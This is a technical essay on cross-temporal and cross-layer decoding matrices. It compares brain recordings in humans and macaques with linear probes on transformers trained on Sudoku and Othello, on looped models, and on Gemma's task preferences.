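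King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) found both a band and a square in one experiment, reported in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes*. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, while people listened to groups of five sounds. In some groups the fifth sound differed from the first four. Decoders could detect this difference between about 100 and 400 milliseconds after the sound, but each one worked only briefly, so the matrix was a diagonal band. When the whole five-sound sequence was unexpected, the brain entered one pattern of activity that lasted several hundred milliseconds, which produced the square.

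The same brain area can produce matrices of different shapes. Among the published matrices that King and Dehaene collected, inferior temporal cortex gave a square for picture categories in a simple attention task and a diagonal in a task with a memory delay. A transformer could likewise keep one variable in a stable code and another in a changing one, so a result for truth may not hold for other variables.

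Asymmetries are harder to interpret than squares and bands. King and Dehaene simulated a fixed pattern that slowly grew stronger, and their decoders did better when trained on the strong signal and tested on the weak one than the other way round. The transfer formula predicts the opposite. If direction and noise stay the same, an ideally trained probe's score depends only on the signal's strength at the test moment, so it does best when tested on the strong signal. The difference presumably comes from fitting classifiers to a limited number of noisy trials. A growing signal can therefore produce higher scores in either triangle of the matrix.

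### Stable and changing periods of one memory

In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) tested in four macaques whether an animal that remembers a location for several seconds keeps it in one pattern of activity throughout. A spot appeared briefly on a screen, and after a delay the monkey had to look at where it had been. The largest experiment had four possible locations, a three-second delay and 698 neurons. Another had eight locations, a variable delay and 139 neurons.

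For each pair of locations, Spaak and colleagues computed the difference in each neuron's activity. They did this separately in two random halves of the trials and correlated the two sets of differences across neurons. Correlating one half at one moment with the other half at a different moment gives the off-diagonal cells. Without separate halves, the diagonal would be high merely because the same noisy trials were being compared with themselves.

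The code changed while the spot was on the screen and shortly afterwards. It became stable about 1 second after the spot appeared in the first experiment and about 0.8 seconds after it appeared in the second, and patterns from any part of the remaining delay matched one another. In the first experiment, the code changed again when the monkey moved its eyes. A single trial can therefore contain both a diagonal stretch, while the code is changing, and a square, while it is stable.

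Spaak and colleagues also looked in single neurons for the cause of the code's change over time. Of the 324 neurons in the first experiment that responded differently to different locations, 83 changed their preferred location at some point in the trial. Only 10 of 189 did so within the delay, about as many as expected by chance. Other neurons kept their preference but were active at different times, in an order that recurred from trial to trial. When the researchers simulated a population whose neurons never changed their preference, the code changed less over time but still changed considerably.

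The relative distances between the average patterns for the eight locations stayed largely stable, even though the patterns themselves changed. Across the 28 pairs of locations, the distances during the early cue period correlated at 0.91 with those during the delay.

If all the distances between a set of points are the same at two moments, a rotation and a shift (and perhaps a reflection) will map the first set exactly onto the second. The result is therefore consistent with a rotated code, but it doesn't rule out a re-encoded one. Eight places on a circle naturally have neighbours close together and opposites far apart, so a circuit that recomputed the location in another form might well produce the same arrangement. The test is uninformative for a variable with only two values, such as true and false, because there is only one distance to compare.

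Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2017), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember either a location or the frequency of a vibration during a delay. The activity of individual neurons varied strongly over the delay, but a few directions in the space of population activity carried the remembered item in a stable form.

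A transfer matrix can miss a stable part of a variable's code. Suppose the variable's two classes are separated by 2 in one coordinate that never changes, and by 2 in another coordinate that is different at every moment. The noise in each coordinate is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained at one moment weights both coordinates equally. Its AUC is 0.98 at that moment but 0.84 at any other, because it loses half of its signal. A probe that reads only the unchanging coordinate has an AUC of 0.92 at every moment. An experimenter can find such a probe by training on data from many moments together, though a probe trained this way can also succeed by adding up unrelated codes.

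A code may be more stable while the input is still present. Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo (2017), in *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, recorded 272 prefrontal neurons in two macaques that had to match the direction of moving dots. In half of the task conditions the dots stayed on the screen, and in the other half they disappeared and the monkey had to remember their direction. In both cases, almost every decoder worked above chance at almost every other time. But with the dots visible, a decoder did about as well in 70 per cent of the delay's time windows as in the one it was trained on, compared with 33 per cent when the monkey had to remember the direction. The researchers suggest that constant input from the screen stabilised the activity.

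### When a lower score counts as a changed code

That last comparison measures each off-diagonal score against only the diagonal score for the training window. This can mislead when the signal changes in strength. If a variable keeps its direction but its separation falls from 3 to 1, the early decoder's AUC drops from 0.98 to 0.76, which is also the best AUC that a decoder trained at the later time can reach.

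Myers, Rohenkohl and colleagues (2015), in *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, used a stricter test. They infer a dynamic code between two moments only if the off-diagonal score is significantly below both of the matching diagonal scores. Writing $A(i,j)$ for the score of a decoder trained at $i$ and tested at $j$, the condition is

$$A(i,j) < A(i,i) \quad\text{and}\quad A(i,j) < A(j,j)$$

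Comparing with $A(j,j)$ rules out the possibility that the signal had faded by the time of the test. Comparing with $A(i,i)$ shows whether the decoder was already poor at the time it was trained. If the signal at $i$ is weak, the decoder's direction will contain a lot of error, and it may do worse at $j$ than a decoder trained at $j$, even though the code is the same at both times.

Ten people watched a stream of striped patches and pressed a button whenever a patch had the orientation they were looking for. Each person saw 7,680 patches while the researchers recorded MEG and electrical signals from the scalp (EEG). Decoders could read a patch's orientation from roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds after it appeared. Within that period, decoders trained at one time and tested at another scored lower than decoders trained and tested at either of those times. The orientation the person was looking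 for was also decodable, but its scores did not drop significantly when the training and testing times differed.

In part of the matrix for patch orientation, decoding was significantly above chance but significantly below both diagonal scores. Myers and colleagues note that this can happen when a changing pattern and a lasting one are both present, as in the two-coordinate example above. Passing the test therefore does not rule out a stable pattern.

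Applied to a matrix of probe scores, the criterion behaves as follows in four made-up cases, three of which have come up already:

| Case | Own AUC, early and late | Early probe tested late | Late probe tested early | Cells that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction, separation falls from 3 to 1 | 0.98 and 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 | None |
| One lasting and one temporary coordinate | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Both |
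| Old copy stays, stronger copy added | 0.92 and 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 | Late to early only |
| Turn of 60°, separation rises from 2 to 6 | 0.92 and 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 | Late to early only |

The last row shows that the criterion can miss a large turn. The variable is so much easier to read at the late moment that the early probe scores better there than at its own moment, so its forward cell fails the test. Spaak and colleagues used the same criterion, but their score was a correlation between two patterns, so they could treat the two cells of a pair as equivalent. With probe scores the two cells can differ, so an experimenter has to test and report forward and backward transfer separately. The added copy and the 60° turn pass in the same cell, so the criterion doesn't distinguish them.

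### Codes that move to avoid collisions

Several researchers have proposed that a changing code protects old information from new input. Libby and Buschman (2021), in *Rotational dynamics reduce interference between sensory and memory representations*, recorded from the auditory cortex of mice that heard sequences of sounds. They found that the activity pattern for a sound rotated over time into a memory pattern at right angles to it. Some neurons kept their preference for one sound over another, while others reversed theirs.

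An example with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose sound A increases the activity of both neurons, $(1, 1)$, and sound B decreases it, $(-1, -1)$. After a moment, the first neuron keeps its response and the second reverses it, so the memory of A is $(1, -1)$ and the memory of B is $(-1, 1)$. If a new sound then adds $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's recovers only the memory, and adding the two recovers only the new sound. Without the reversal, A followed by B would leave $(0, 0)$, and neither sound could be recovered.

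In *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant*, King and Wyart (2021) recorded EEG from 15 people while showing them a striped patch every 250 milliseconds. Each patch remained decodable for about a second, so the brain carried information about several patches at once. The signals passed along a chain of visual areas, and different areas carried information about patches from different moments.

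A listener has to keep the sounds of a word long enough to recognise the word, and the words long enough to understand the sentence, while new sounds keep arriving. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, recorded MEG from 21 people who listened to two hours of stories. They decoded 54 features in six groups, from speech sounds to meaning. For each group, they compared how long the information was decodable with how long a single decoder kept working. This comparison follows Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022), *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, which measures stability by the length of a matrix's rows and change by the gap between the rows and the diagonal.

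Speech sounds were decodable for 184 milliseconds, but a decoder trained at one moment worked for only 64 milliseconds. For features such as a word's part of speech, the figures were 536 and 224 milliseconds, and for operations on sentence structure, such as opening or closing a phrase, 1,392 and 720. The patterns for larger units generally changed more slowly, although features of a word's form kept one pattern for 384 milliseconds, longer than the higher-level part-of-speech group.

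Decoders for syntactic state, a group of features that includes how deeply a word is embedded in its sentence, worked for 1,600 milliseconds when tested across time, but for only 1,250 when trained and tested at the same time point. Neighbouring words tend to have similar syntactic states, so a decoder that seems to detect a lasting response to one word may be detecting the response to the next. When Gwilliams and colleagues simulated a brief response to each word, syntactic state still appeared to last much longer than the response, and they advise caution about the result from the recordings.

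They also simulated the collision. A feature alternated between +1 and −1 from word to word, and each word produced a response about as long as an average word, 293 milliseconds. When every word used the same pattern at the pace of real speech, the responses overlapped and the decoder could no longer recover the feature. It could recover the feature when there were two-second pauses between words, or when each response moved through three patterns in turn. The simulation shows that moving patterns can prevent collisions in an extreme case, where neighbouring words always have opposite values, but not that the brain changes its patterns for this purpose.

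### Jitter, oscillations and mixed sensors

Differences in timing between trials can hide a diagonal in the matrix. Suppose every trial switches abruptly from pattern A to pattern B, but the time of the switch varies between trials. At an early moment, three quarters of the trials are in A and one quarter are in B. At a late moment, the proportions are reversed. The average patterns at the two moments then have a cosine of 0.6, even though A and B have nothing in common. King and Dehaene found in simulation that such jitter smears the matrix both horizontally and vertically. Overlapping time windows can add to the smearing. Meyers and colleagues counted spikes in 150-millisecond windows placed every 50 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows shared some spikes.

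Jitter can arise in a transformer even though its layers have a fixed order, because the layer at which a computation finishes may differ between inputs. If a model finishes processing easy statements by layer 8 and hard ones only by layer 14, averages across inputs will mix two codes at the layers in between, and two sharp blocks may look like a gradual drift. An experimenter can address this with a method from the 2022 phoneme study, which trained decoders on all the data and then scored subsets of the test trials separately. Scoring easy and hard inputs separately would show whether the change happens at different layers.

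Oscillations can also produce a diagonal band. If two brain sources carry the same variable and oscillate five times a second, a quarter of a cycle apart, the variable is always equally readable from their combined pattern, but the pattern turns through a full circle every 200 milliseconds. A decoder trained at one moment fails 50 milliseconds away, ranks the trials backwards at 100, and works again at 200. A recording shorter than half a cycle would contain only the diagonal band, which an experimenter might mistake for a chain of processing stages. Longer recordings show repeated bands. Myers and colleagues looked for these repeats and found none.

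Frisby, Halai and colleagues (2026), in *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation*, analysed recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of 18 patients as they named drawings of animals and objects. Earlier work on voltages had shown that the code for "animal or not" changed quickly at first and more slowly later. At some electrodes, a rise in voltage indicated "animal" at one moment and "object" at another. Frisby and colleagues found the same rapidly changing code in the signal's power from 4 to 200 cycles per second. Power measures the strength of an oscillation regardless of whether the voltage is rising or falling, so voltage reversals alone are unlikely to explain the change.

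Sensors outside the head cause a different problem, because each one picks up a weighted sum of the activity of many neurons. As King and Wyart explain, successful transfer suggests that similar groups of neurons were active at both moments. But two different groups can produce nearly the same pattern at the sensors, and then the matrix shows a square even though the code has moved from one group to the other. Groups with opposite fields can also partly cancel. If one group keeps a variable at strength +1 and a second group later adds it at strength −2, the sensors show −1, and a decoder trained when only the first group carried the variable ranks the trials backwards, even though that group has not changed.

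King and Dehaene listed several studies with scores below chance and treated such reversals as an open question. In one of the studies, a decoder trained when an image appeared ranked positions in reverse order when the image disappeared. King and Wyart later found that an image's disappearance triggers a wave of activity along the visual areas, opposite in sign to the wave triggered by its appearance.

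The same cancellation is a measurement artefact in MEG, but in a transformer it would be part of the computation, because later layers have access only to the sum. If an early layer writes a variable at strength +1 and a later one writes it at −2 along the same direction, the sum is −1, and the code is reversed for every layer after that.

### From moments to layers

The same transfer formula applies to brain recordings and transformers. It needs two sets of activations in one space, with their averages and covariances, and the sets can come from two moments or, as in the Greek word-order study by Zacharopoulos and colleagues, from two layers. It is harder to determine whether a square or diagonal pattern has the same explanation in brains and transformers.

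A residual stream keeps what a layer writes to it by default, but activity in a neural circuit dies away unless input or the circuit itself sustains it. A square in a brain recording is therefore evidence that something sustained the pattern of activity, while a square in a transformer may only show that no later layer changed the pattern. The stream is more like the condition in the moving-dots experiment where the dots stayed on the screen than the one where the monkey had to remember them.

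Brains and transformers also differ in how they read a code. A brain area has nearly the same connections at the beginning and end of a one-second trial, so it must read a changing code through fixed connections. Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo name this as an open problem. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, which training has fitted to the stream at that depth, so layer 20 can learn to read a code that layer 6 could not. A transformer can therefore handle a change of code more easily, and a stable code is weaker evidence that the network needs stability. Networks that apply the same layer many times are closer to the brain in this respect.

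Transformers are easier to measure than brains. The same input gives the same activations on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the experimenter can save every coordinate for every input. Scatter within a class therefore comes from differences between inputs rather than measurement noise. The experimenter can also follow individual statements from layer to layer, which is necessary to tell an added copy from a rotation of the whole space. Many monkey studies don't allow this because their artificial trials combine activity from neurons recorded at different times.

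The statistical tests used on brain recordings need some adjustment for transformers. Myers and colleagues tested whether an effect was consistent across ten people. Resampling the inputs to one trained network only shows that the result holds for that network. A claim about transformers of a certain kind would require training several with different random seeds.

Token position is a closer counterpart to time in a transformer than depth is. A listener hears words one after another, and a language model receives them at successive positions, while the layers above a position work on words that have already arrived. To repeat the speech experiment in a model, one would keep the layer fixed, train a probe to read a feature of a word at that word's position, and test it at the positions of the next few words. Gwilliams and colleagues compare their moving patterns to position codes in transformers,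 especially one that rotates parts of a token's representation by an angle that depends on its position, but they didn't test the comparison.

Token positions also remove the most obvious reason for collisions, because each token has its own vector. The fifth word of a sentence doesn't have to share storage with the sixth, and later tokens can attend to either. Collisions can occur where attention gathers several words into one vector, as at the full stop of a statement, and where later layers write new information into a residual stream with limited space.

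Conclusions that depend only on geometry therefore apply to layers as well as to time. In any system, if two layers' own probes work well but neither transfers to the other layer, the probes read different things. Comparing a transfer score with both diagonal scores also works across layers, as does comparing distances when a variable has enough values. But across layers, a square of high transfer scores doesn't imply that the code is actively maintained, and a fast-changing code doesn't imply a low level of processing.

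Transformers may rotate a variable's code to protect it from interference, but this is only a hypothesis, which experiments could test. If it is right, the code should rotate at or before the layer where new information arrives along its old direction, and the codes of variables whose directions later layers reuse should rotate more than others. Keeping the code in its old direction at that layer should damage the old variable, the new one, or both. If it damages neither, the code may have rotated for some other reason, or for none that matters to the computation.

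## Transfer between layers in models trained on puzzles and games

A transfer test is easiest to interpret when the experimenter can compute the true value of every variable. This is hard with ordinary text, because someone has to label the examples and nobody knows in advance which variables the network uses. In a board game, a short program can compute the exact state of every square after every move, even in Othello, where the colour of a disc depends on the moves in a complicated way. This made the board a natural target for the probes in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello move sequences.

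Artificial languages have the same advantage. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a transformer on 32-symbol sentences, each generated from a tree of hidden symbols. Because they knew the whole tree, they could fit the code of each symbol at every layer and position. At the second position, the first layer replaced the code of the symbol there with the code of the hidden symbol that had generated the first pair. A probe for the visible symbol should do much worse after that layer because the network has moved on to another variable, not because it has changed the code of the old one. (Cagnetta and Acevedo compared codes between positions, not between layers.)

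The experimenter can also compute the best possible score. The grammar in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) produces ambiguous sentences, but a standard parsing algorithm gives the exact probability of each hidden symbol. This shows whether a probe scores low because the network fell short or because the sentence is ambiguous. Short symbolic programs give the same control to researchers who study how transformers bind variables to values. A transformer with hand-written weights would give even more control, since its designer would know each variable's code as well as its value.

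### The Sudoku model

For the Sudoku study, Kniazev and Fijalkow used a solver to write out solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, with one token for each digit placed in a cell. The solver placed forced digits first and guessed only when it found none. A transformer with 8 layers and 576 numbers per token learned to continue these solutions, and it solved 97.5 per cent of 150,000 new puzzles.

The researchers first looked for a representation of the Sudoku board cell by cell, as earlier work had done with Othello. Probes for the digit in each of the 81 cells reached only about 80 per cent accuracy. Two other sets of probes were perfect in the middle layers. A set of 729 predicted whether a particular digit could still go in a particular cell, and a set of 243 predicted whether a particular digit was already present in a particular row, column or box.

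The probe directions show how the two sets are related. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. Suppose that the network has a separate direction for the digit's presence in each of these groups, all of equal length and at right angles. The best direction for the cell is then

$$w_{\text{cell}} \propto -(u_{\text{row}} + u_{\text{column}} + u_{\text{box}})$$

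Two cells that share only a row have one of the three terms (row, column and box) in common, so their probes should have a cosine similarity of 1/3. The similarity should be 2/3 for cells that share a row and a box, and 0 for cells that share nothing. At layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02. The network seems to track rows, columns and boxes, and the cell-level answers follow from them.

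They then tested each layer's 243 probes at every other layer. This gave the block described earlier, with near-perfect transfer among layers 4 to 7, while probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at all later layers. They also tested whether the network uses these directions. At the marker that ends the clues, they changed the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in that row, column and box. At layer 4, this lowered the network's raw score for the move from 16.8 to −7.9, and the network nearly always chose another move.

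The output weights may help explain why the code stays the same across so many layers. The network scores each possible move by comparing the final activations with a vector for that move, and these vectors are also organised by rows, columns and boxes. Attention heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 write directly along these vectors, lowering the scores of digits already present in a group. Sharing a code could help several layers contribute to one fixed readout.

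Kniazev and Fijalkow claim stability only up to layer 7. At layer 8, newly trained probes for the 243 variables were still nearly perfect, so the information was still present. But the probes for possible digits became much worse, and their geometry changed. The average cosine between probes for cells in neighbouring boxes, with no shared row or column, rose from 0.04 at layer 7 to 0.22 at layer 8.

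The last feed-forward part probably contributes to this change. It contains 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Each neuron then raises the scores of all nine digits in that cell by about 3, which leads the network to fill that cell. The correct digit usually has the highest score already, so the equal increase leaves it on top. But raising the scores of possible and impossible digits alike may make it harder for a probe to tell them apart.

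### A threshold that stopped working

When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes to later points in the solution, accuracy fell sharply but AUC stayed high. The contrast was most extreme at layer 8, where AUC never fell below about 0.98 but the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities approached 1 by the end of the puzzle. An error that high means the probe was confident and wrong in almost all its predictions.

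They blame thresholds set on boards with fewer digits present. But the change in the proportion of present digits can't be the whole explanation. At the end of the clues, the probes separated present from absent digits perfectly, so if the scores of the two groups had stayed the same, the old threshold would have kept working however many digits were present. The scores of present digits must therefore have fallen below the threshold, which means the activations also shifted by an offset or changed scale. One possible cause is that attention averages over the tokens it reads, so each placed digit may count for less as the solution gets longer.

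### Do the early layers lack the variable?

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the representation is absent in layers 1 to 3 and appears at layer 4. The matrix doesn't establish this, because a probe that is right about most groups can still have an exact-match score near zero.

Whether a row contains a 5 is a simple variable. Each digit can appear only once in a row, so the variable is the sum of nine yes-or-no inputs, one for each possible clue. A single attention head that averaged the clues could in principle make it readable at layer 1. Probes trained and tested at the same layer reach a nearly perfect AUC only at layer 4, so the early layers seem to hold less of the information, though they may still hold a good deal of it.

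The intervention also had large effects in the early layers, lowering the target move's score by 14.0, 8.7 and 15.1 points at the first three depths, compared with 24.8 at the peak. (The intervention results number the layers from 0 to 7 and the probe results from 1 to 8, so the two numberings may be off by one.) This suggests that the early directions already affect the output, but a large push in almost any direction might disrupt the network, and Kniazev and Fijalkow don't compare their directions with random ones.

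An AUC for each cell of the matrix would help show whether the code changes between layers. If a layer-3 probe had an AUC of 0.9 at both layer 3 and layer 5, the later code would already be present at layer 3 in a weaker form. A drop from 0.9 at layer 3 to 0.5 at layer 5 would mean the code had changed.

The simplicity of the variable also limits what we can conclude from a perfect score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing each probe with a floor, the score that a simple description of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. For the 243 Sudoku variables, a linear probe given a plain list of the clues would already be perfect, so the floor equals the ceiling. The Sudoku probes therefore show at which layer the network has gathered the clues in a usable form, but not that it has worked out anything beyond them.

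### Othello and the choice of variable

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move flips the opponent's discs it encloses in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. Othello-GPT, a model with 8 layers and 512 numbers per token, learned to predict legal moves without ever seeing a board. The first researchers to probe it could read the board with small neural networks but not with linear probes, and concluded that its code for the board was nonlinear.

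Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the question. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Probe | Earliest layer probed | Next layer | Best layer |
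|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 98.7 |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.6 |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc of the player about to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The colour of the disc is then

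$$c = m \cdot p$$

with $+1$ for black. If the network stores $m$ along a direction $v$, black discs lie on the positive side of $v$ when black is to move and on the negative side when white is. Averaged over both kinds of move, black and white discs have the same position along $v$. The network may also store $p$ along a direction of its own, but a linear probe can only add the two values, not multiply them.

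A transfer test across token positions could mislead if it used the wrong labels. A black-or-white probe trained when black is to move would work perfectly two moves later, but one move later it would rank the discs backwards. The transfer matrix would be a checkerboard of ones and zeros, like the one an oscillating brain signal produces, and an experimenter might conclude that the code reverses at every move. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the same activations would give ones throughout the matrix. A single probe with these labels is highly accurate over odd and even moves together, which shows that this code hardly changes between them.

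The wrong labels can also make a code look stable. The linear black-or-white probe scores about 75 per cent at every layer after the first, which might be mistaken for an imperfect but lasting code. Garg trained classifiers on a description of the moves that included who placed each disc but ignored all flips, and they reached 80 per cent, more than the 74 per cent Garg uses for the linear probe. When the labels are "mine" and "yours", the same description gives 81 per cent, well below the linear probe's 99, so only the mine-or-yours probe's accuracy requires the network to have worked out the flips.

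A similar mistake could make a variable's code appear to change between layers. Suppose early layers encode who placed each disc, later layers encode who owns it now, and the network erases the first variable once it has computed the second. The two variables agree for every disc that was never flipped, so a probe trained at an early layer to predict the current owner would do fairly well by detecting who placed the disc, but it would fail at later layers. The matrix would show two blocks, as if the network had re-encoded ownership, although neither variable had changed its code. Testing the early probe only on discs whose owner has changed would reveal the mistake, just as testing on negated statements did for the early truth probes of Poulis and colleagues.

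A single probe can also mix variables that settle at different depths. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy right after the first layer's attention, while their readings of which discs a move had flipped kept improving over several layers. A three-way probe for mine, yours and empty combines an early variable, whether a square is occupied, with a later one, whose disc is on it, so a transfer matrix should treat them separately.

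Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained linear probes at every layer of an Othello model and found that accuracy rose with depth. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. The features in layer 1 mostly tracked corners and edges, and those in layers 2 to 4 were best at identifying discs that could no longer be flipped, although this varied between training runs. Du and colleagues fitted the probes and autoencoders separately at each layer, as Nanda and colleagues had done with their probes, so their results show which variables can be read at each depth but not whether a variable keeps the same code across layers. No Othello study seems to have tested a board probe on a layer other than the one it was trained on.

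*mOthello* (2024) tests whether a probe trained on Othello games written in one vocabulary of moves can read the board from games written in another. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on ordinary Othello and on a copy with scrambled move tokens. The probe directions for the two games were no more alike than random ones, with an average cosine of about 0.03. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other as closely as possible, the average was 0.98. The same procedure raised the cosine between random sets of directions to 0.68, so fitting alone can produce a fairly high cosine.

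They then fitted one rotation to the activations of all layers together. When they applied it to activations from the ordinary game at any single layer except the last, the network could predict moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly. This shows that the relation between the two games' codes is the same at all those layers, but not that the board's code is the same. If the ordinary game's code at layer $\ell$ is $c_\ell$ and the scrambled game's code is $\Omega c_\ell$, the rotation $\Omega$ works at every layer even if $c_\ell$ changes direction from one layer to the next.

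### Networks that use the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times. Each pass applies the same weights to the previous pass's output, so one would expect a variable's code to be more stable than in an ordinary transformer.

Balef and Eggensperger (2026), in *LoopICL*, compared a network that stacks six blocks with separate weights to networks that apply a single block repeatedly. The networks predict the class of a row in a table from other rows whose classes are known. At each step, Balef and Eggensperger trained a logistic regression to read the class from the activations, then tested it at all the other steps. AUC at those other steps was near chance in the stacked network and high in the looped ones.

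Shared weights may not be the only reason the looped networks kept the class in one form. In training, the number of passes varied from 1 to 8, and one decoder had to read the output of whichever pass came last, whereas the stacked network's decoder only received the output of the sixth block. Training a looped network with a fixed number of passes would help separate the two effects. The stacked network also hardly separated the classes in its early blocks, so some of its low scores may occur because the variable was missing, not because its code changed.

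The looped networks had asymmetric matrices, and the asymmetry depended on how far each pass could move the activations. If $x$ is the state before a pass and $\tilde{x}$ is the block's output, the new state is

$$x + \alpha(\tilde{x} - x)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, classifiers transferred better to later steps than to earlier ones, which would fit an added code. With $\alpha = 1/L$, where $L$ is the intended number of passes, they transferred better to earlier steps. When the network ran for more than $L$ passes, classifiers from the extra steps still worked at earlier steps, but those from earlier steps failed at the extra ones.

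Balef and Eggensperger suggest that the extra passes overwrite features built up during the first $L$ passes. If so, the class must have been readable in at least two ways, because the late classifiers rely on something already present in the early steps. Noise could produce the same pattern without overwriting if the extra passes greatly increase the variance along a direction that only the late classifiers have learned to ignore.

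Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in Ouro, a language model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probes rank possible answers to a question by quality. Probes from the fourth loop worked almost as well on the first loop as its own probes did, within 0.02 in accuracy at layers 16 and 24 and 0.05 at layer 8. Probes from the first loop lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy when tested on the fourth. That loss alone could suggest a change of code, but Kirin's explanation is that the first loop holds the information weakly in much the same direction, so a probe trained there estimates that direction poorly. If so, more training data should shrink the loss.

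A model can use the same direction in every loop without carrying the information from one loop to the next. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) follows concepts through Ouro with a readout based on the network's derivatives, and finds that the model destroys a concept at the boundary between loops and recomputes it in the next one. The two results are compatible because Kirin compares the same layer in different loops, and the same weights may well write a recomputed variable in the same direction. In Huginn, another looped model, a concept found in the second or third pass stays readable through the last of the sixteen passes, but only because the model adds the encoded input again at each pass.

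The choice of variable also matters in looped models. The networks in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) receive a map that gives each node's successor and have to name the node eight steps from a starting point. One of them applies a two-layer block eight times and is trained only on the final answer. When the researchers applied its final readout after every pass, it gave the node reached so far, which advanced by about one node per pass on some walks and two on others. Someone who labelled every pass with the final answer would see this readout fail halfway through and might wrongly infer that the code had changed. The right labels aren't obvious even in this simple task, because the number of steps per pass varies between walks.

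## Transfer between layers in pretrained language models

Researchers who probe pretrained language models take their labels from datasets or from the model's own behaviour, and many train a separate probe at each depth they study. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small neural network at each layer to predict the coordinates of a described location. In most settings, the error is lowest near the last layer. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trains emotion probes at five depths, and accuracy peaked halfway through Llama 3.2-3B and three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. These results can't show whether a place or an emotion keeps the same code across layers, because each probe was tested only on the layer it was trained on.

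Two studies from 2026 tested probes on layers other than the ones they were trained on. One probed for a model's preferences between tasks, and the other probed for word order in Greek sentences.

### Preferences in Gemma

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* measures the preferences of Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, by giving it two tasks at a time and letting it choose which one to carry out. The pool of 6,000 tasks includes maths problems, everyday chat requests and harmful requests. The paper uses the choices to estimate a utility for each task, which is higher the more strongly the model prefers that task to others. It then trains linear probes to predict the utilities from the residual stream at the token that closes the user's turn, recorded while the model is shown one task at a time.

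They did this at 20 layers between layer 2 and layer 59. The probe at layer 2 already had a correlation of about 0.6 with the utilities of unseen tasks. The correlation rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32. It then declined slowly, and nothing in this curve suggests a change of code.

Probes trained on any layer from about 26 onwards predicted the utilities at the other late layers nearly as well as those layers' own probes did. Transfer between early and late layers was poor in both directions.

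Each cell of this matrix is a correlation between a probe's predictions and the utilities, so an offset shift can't affect it. It is also easier to interpret than an AUC. Let $u$ be the utility, $h_j$ the activations at layer $j$, and $w_j$ the least-squares probe there. The errors of a least-squares probe are uncorrelated with every linear function of $h_j$. The predictions of a probe from layer $i$ therefore have the same covariance with $u$ as with the predictions of $w_j$, which gives

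$$r_{i\to j} = r_{j\to j}\cdot \text{corr}(w_i\cdot h_j,\; w_j\cdot h_j)$$

Dividing a cell by the diagonal cell in its column gives the correlation between the two probes' predictions, without converting to $d'$ first. For example, a transferred score of 0.78 at a layer whose own probe reaches 0.82 means that the predictions correlate at 0.95. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, so the relation holds only approximately for their probes. Even so, it shows that probes in the late block, where scores stay close to the diagonal values, make nearly the same predictions.

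The researchers also computed the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of probes. They found two groups of similar probes, one from layer 2 to layer 17 and the other from layer 29 to layer 59. Cosines within the later group were at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers. Probes from the early group were close to orthogonal to those from the later group.

Both maps show the change in the same place, but the late probes are less similar by cosine than by their predictions. Some of the difference comes from the choice of training tasks. When the researchers refitted the layer-32 probe without one of their five source datasets, its cosine with the original was between 0.71 and 0.96, depending on which dataset they left out. A cosine of 0.7 between two late layers is therefore weak evidence that the code has changed direction.

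Another experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence that probes can transfer despite a low cosine. The researchers trained a probe on the model's preferences under each of seven personas, such as a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. The average cosine between these probes was 0.09, yet when they were applied to one another's personas, their predictions correlated with the true utilities at about 0.44 on average. The near-zero cosine between early-layer and late-layer probes is therefore also weak evidence that something changed between those layers, and the failed transfer is better evidence.

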